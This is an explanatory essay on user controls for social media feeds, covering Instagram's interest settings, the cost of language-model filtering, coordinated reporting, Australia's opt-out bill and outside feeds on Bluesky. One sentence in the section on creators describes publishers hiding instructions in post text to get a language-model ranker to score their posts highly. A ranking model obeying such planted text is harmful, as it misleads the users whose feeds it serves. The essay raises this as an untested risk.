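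Your Algorithm shows the conflict on a small scale. People were more likely to like a recommended video if it matched an interest they had added. These videos also received 6.44 positive taps on Instagram's content controls for each negative one, compared with 2.95 for other recommendations. But people spent 10 per cent less time on each matching video, and the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher.

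If matching videos made up 5 per cent of someone's feed, and the person watched the same number of videos as before but spent 10 per cent less time on each matching one, their total viewing would fall by 0.5 per cent. Companies will notice a loss of that size, because they report much smaller gains as successes: Google reported 0.04 per cent more watch time from its interest profiles, and Kuaishou reported 0.139 per cent more time in its app.

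Low use would hide most of the loss in viewing time. If 3 per cent of people had added interests, average viewing across the platform would fall by only 0.015 per cent. Promoting the control to everyone would make the loss visible, so a company that tracks viewing time has more reason to offer the control than to advertise it.

This is a worst case, because people who get what they asked for may watch more videos or return more often. Guo and colleagues don't publish the effect of adding interests on total time or retention. Videos that matched an added interest got 26 per cent more viewing time and 1.9 times the rate of likes than videos people reached through Instagram's search. So people don't seem to find requested subjects dull in general, but videos on those subjects have a harder time competing with ones picked by a recommender trained to hold people's attention.

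### The cost of reading every post

The most careful way to follow a user's request is to have a language model check each candidate post against it. If a feed considers 1,000 posts per visit, each 500 tokens long, and a small model costs 5 cents per million tokens, each visit would use 500,000 tokens and cost 2.5 cents. At ten visits a day, that comes to about $91 a year per user.

If the model read only the 50 posts ranked highest by the ordinary system, the cost would fall to about $4.60, but the model could choose only from those posts. If the platform did this just for the 3 per cent of people who had made a request, the cost averaged over all users would be 14 cents each. Careful reading is therefore affordable when few people use the control, and would be much more expensive if the control became popular. CTRL-Rec avoids most of this cost, but it never rereads the posts.

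Some models are too slow to use, whatever they cost. Xu and colleagues considered versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a related version with 1 billion. They rejected the largest because it needed too much memory and answered too slowly for a person waiting for the feed. The smallest was too inaccurate, since only 7.8 per cent of the posts it labelled as matches were correct. Training helped more than size did, as the trained 8-billion version found 75 per cent of the true matches, compared with 49 per cent for the untrained 70-billion version.

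CLEAR, the system behind Your Algorithm, keeps language models away from most individual posts and uses them to write profiles. Guo and colleagues report several savings, each measured from its own starting point:

| Change | Saving |
| --- | --- |
| Group related events before the model reads them | 39.5% fewer tokens |
| Limit how much history the model reads | About 39% fewer processors |
| Update the old profile instead of writing a new one | About 35% fewer processors than with the limited history alone |
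| Check each distinct interest once, not once per user | About 98% fewer checks |

The last saving is large because people share interests. If 50 people have "gardening" in their profiles, the system can check the phrase's wording and sensitivity once instead of 50 times.

Guo and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about 216 times as much to run as a model of the size they chose. The smaller model does worse mainly on less prominent interests. Cost no longer prevents a large platform from offering steering, as Meta's deployments show, but it limits how thoroughly the system can process a person's history and the posts they might want.

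### Coordinated reports and creators who adapt

People can misuse controls when their feedback affects what others see. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people strategically report or block posts to lower them in other people's feeds. They cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users used such tools to benefit themselves or a cause.

X's formula gives a heavy negative weight to a predicted report. It doesn't directly count other people's reports, but the model that makes the prediction has to learn from past ones. If a group systematically reported one author, the model could come to predict that other viewers would report that author too.

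Platforms have responded by capping the influence of these signals and by scoring how far they trust each user. Suppose 500 organised accounts report one post and 40 unconnected people report another. If moderators have upheld 5 per cent of the organised accounts' past reports and 90 per cent of the others', a trust score that weights each report by that record gives the first post 25 points and the second 36, so the 40 reports count for more than the 500. However, newcomers have no record, and a group could build a good one before abusing it.

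A platform can also look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse group of people were a good way to identify accounts that posted low-quality content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a similar method on Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by people who have disagreed on other topics. An attacker would then have to recruit accounts with different histories, which is harder than gathering allies.

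The simplest defence is to let a request change only the feed of the person who made it. Nobody can then use "fewer posts by this journalist" to hide the journalist's posts from other people. But the platform would also lose the improvements that negative feedback brings to other people's feeds, including Facebook's reduction in inflammatory content. A reasonable compromise is to apply the request fully to the person's own feed and give it a small, capped influence on everyone else's.

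Creators can still adapt to what users ask for when the requests are private. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based pages and groups. They mainly copied content that had already drawn high engagement. If many people start asking for "calm, factual news", some publishers will put those words on posts that are neither calm nor factual.

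Systems that compare short texts are the easiest for publishers to fool. A model that examines the whole video is harder to fool but costs more. Publishers might also hide instructions in a post's text, telling the language model to give the post a high score. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report testing for such tricks, and a method that works on today's posts could get worse as publishers learn how it selects posts.

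### Do controls shift responsibility to users?

Critics object that controls make users responsible for problems the company created. Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, argued that platforms "have been optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). If she is right, a "less of this" button leaves the aim of the ranking unchanged, and users have to correct its results themselves.

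The objection is strongest for harmful content, because people usually have to see something before they know to reject it. Cybersmile's volunteers opened eight new accounts on TikTok and Instagram, four of them posing as 15-year-olds. Harmful content appeared within as little as 16 seconds on an adult account and eight minutes on a child's. The volunteers replayed harmful videos, which probably increased how much they saw later but can't explain the first exposure. Nobody could have written a useful request in 16 seconds, and children shouldn't have to write one to avoid harmful content.

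This argument is weaker for matters of taste. No company can know without asking that the reader with the sick friend has read enough about the disease, or that a dieter enjoys cake videos as a substitute for cake. Leaving such choices entirely to the company would also give it more power over the feed. It would be fair to hold the platform responsible for what it recommends by default, including to people who never open the settings, and to use controls for wishes that differ from person to person.

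Australia's bill would require a pop-up letting people opt out of algorithmic feeds, with fines of up to A$109 million. Most experts would have preferred the feed without algorithms to be the default, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). The bill advanced further in the Senate in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*). The like-count figures suggest that a new default would reach far more people than a pop-up. But in the 2020 experiments, nearly chronological feeds raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, probably because ordinary ranking includes quality terms that sorting by date leaves out.

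A related charge is that controls mainly reassure people. Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that this is possible, since the new buttons attracted more clicks even in the version that ignored people's answers. A company could therefore point to rising use of a control that did nothing. Meta's experiments showed that edits to Your Algorithm change what people see, so it does more than reassure them.

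It is also unclear whether reassuring users is commercially worthwhile, since the workshop found no strong evidence that explaining recommendations keeps people on a service. The more serious worry is that a company can cite a working control as a reason for regulators to leave the default alone, even if only a few per cent of people use the control. Publishing how many people use it, alongside its measured effects, would make that argument easier to judge.

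### Feeds run by outsiders

Bluesky lets outside developers run feeds, so people can change who ranks what they see without leaving the network. A developer who doesn't sell advertising has less reason to maximise viewing time. One person who enjoys tuning a feed can also design it for thousands of others, and picking a ready-made feed takes them less effort than setting sliders or writing a request.

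People who seek out steerable recommenders do use their controls. Participants in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), which tested a recommender that let users control filtering, made 248 changes to settings and chose "don't recommend" at least 79 times. But people who volunteer for a study of user control are probably more interested in settings than most people.

Few people have yet moved to such networks. *Threads is nearing X's daily app users, new data shows* describes a graph in which Bluesky's usage is near the bottom and declining slightly. MySky has 60,000 daily users, which is encouraging for an independent feed but tiny compared with Instagram's audience. Choosing a feed is itself a control that people have to use, so most may stay with whatever the app shows first.

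Independent developers must also pay for computing. At the invented prices above, reading 50 posts per visit for 60,000 people would cost about $274,000 a year. A developer could charge a subscription, which would exclude some people, or sell advertising, which would bring back the incentive to hold users' attention. Every extra service that handles a person's history also adds privacy risks.

On other networks, outsiders who build a feed depend on the posts the platform sends them, as the browser extension in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* did. An outside feed for Instagram would need Meta to share the candidate posts its retrieval system finds, as well as the finished feed. Meta has little commercial reason to help a competitor for its users' time.
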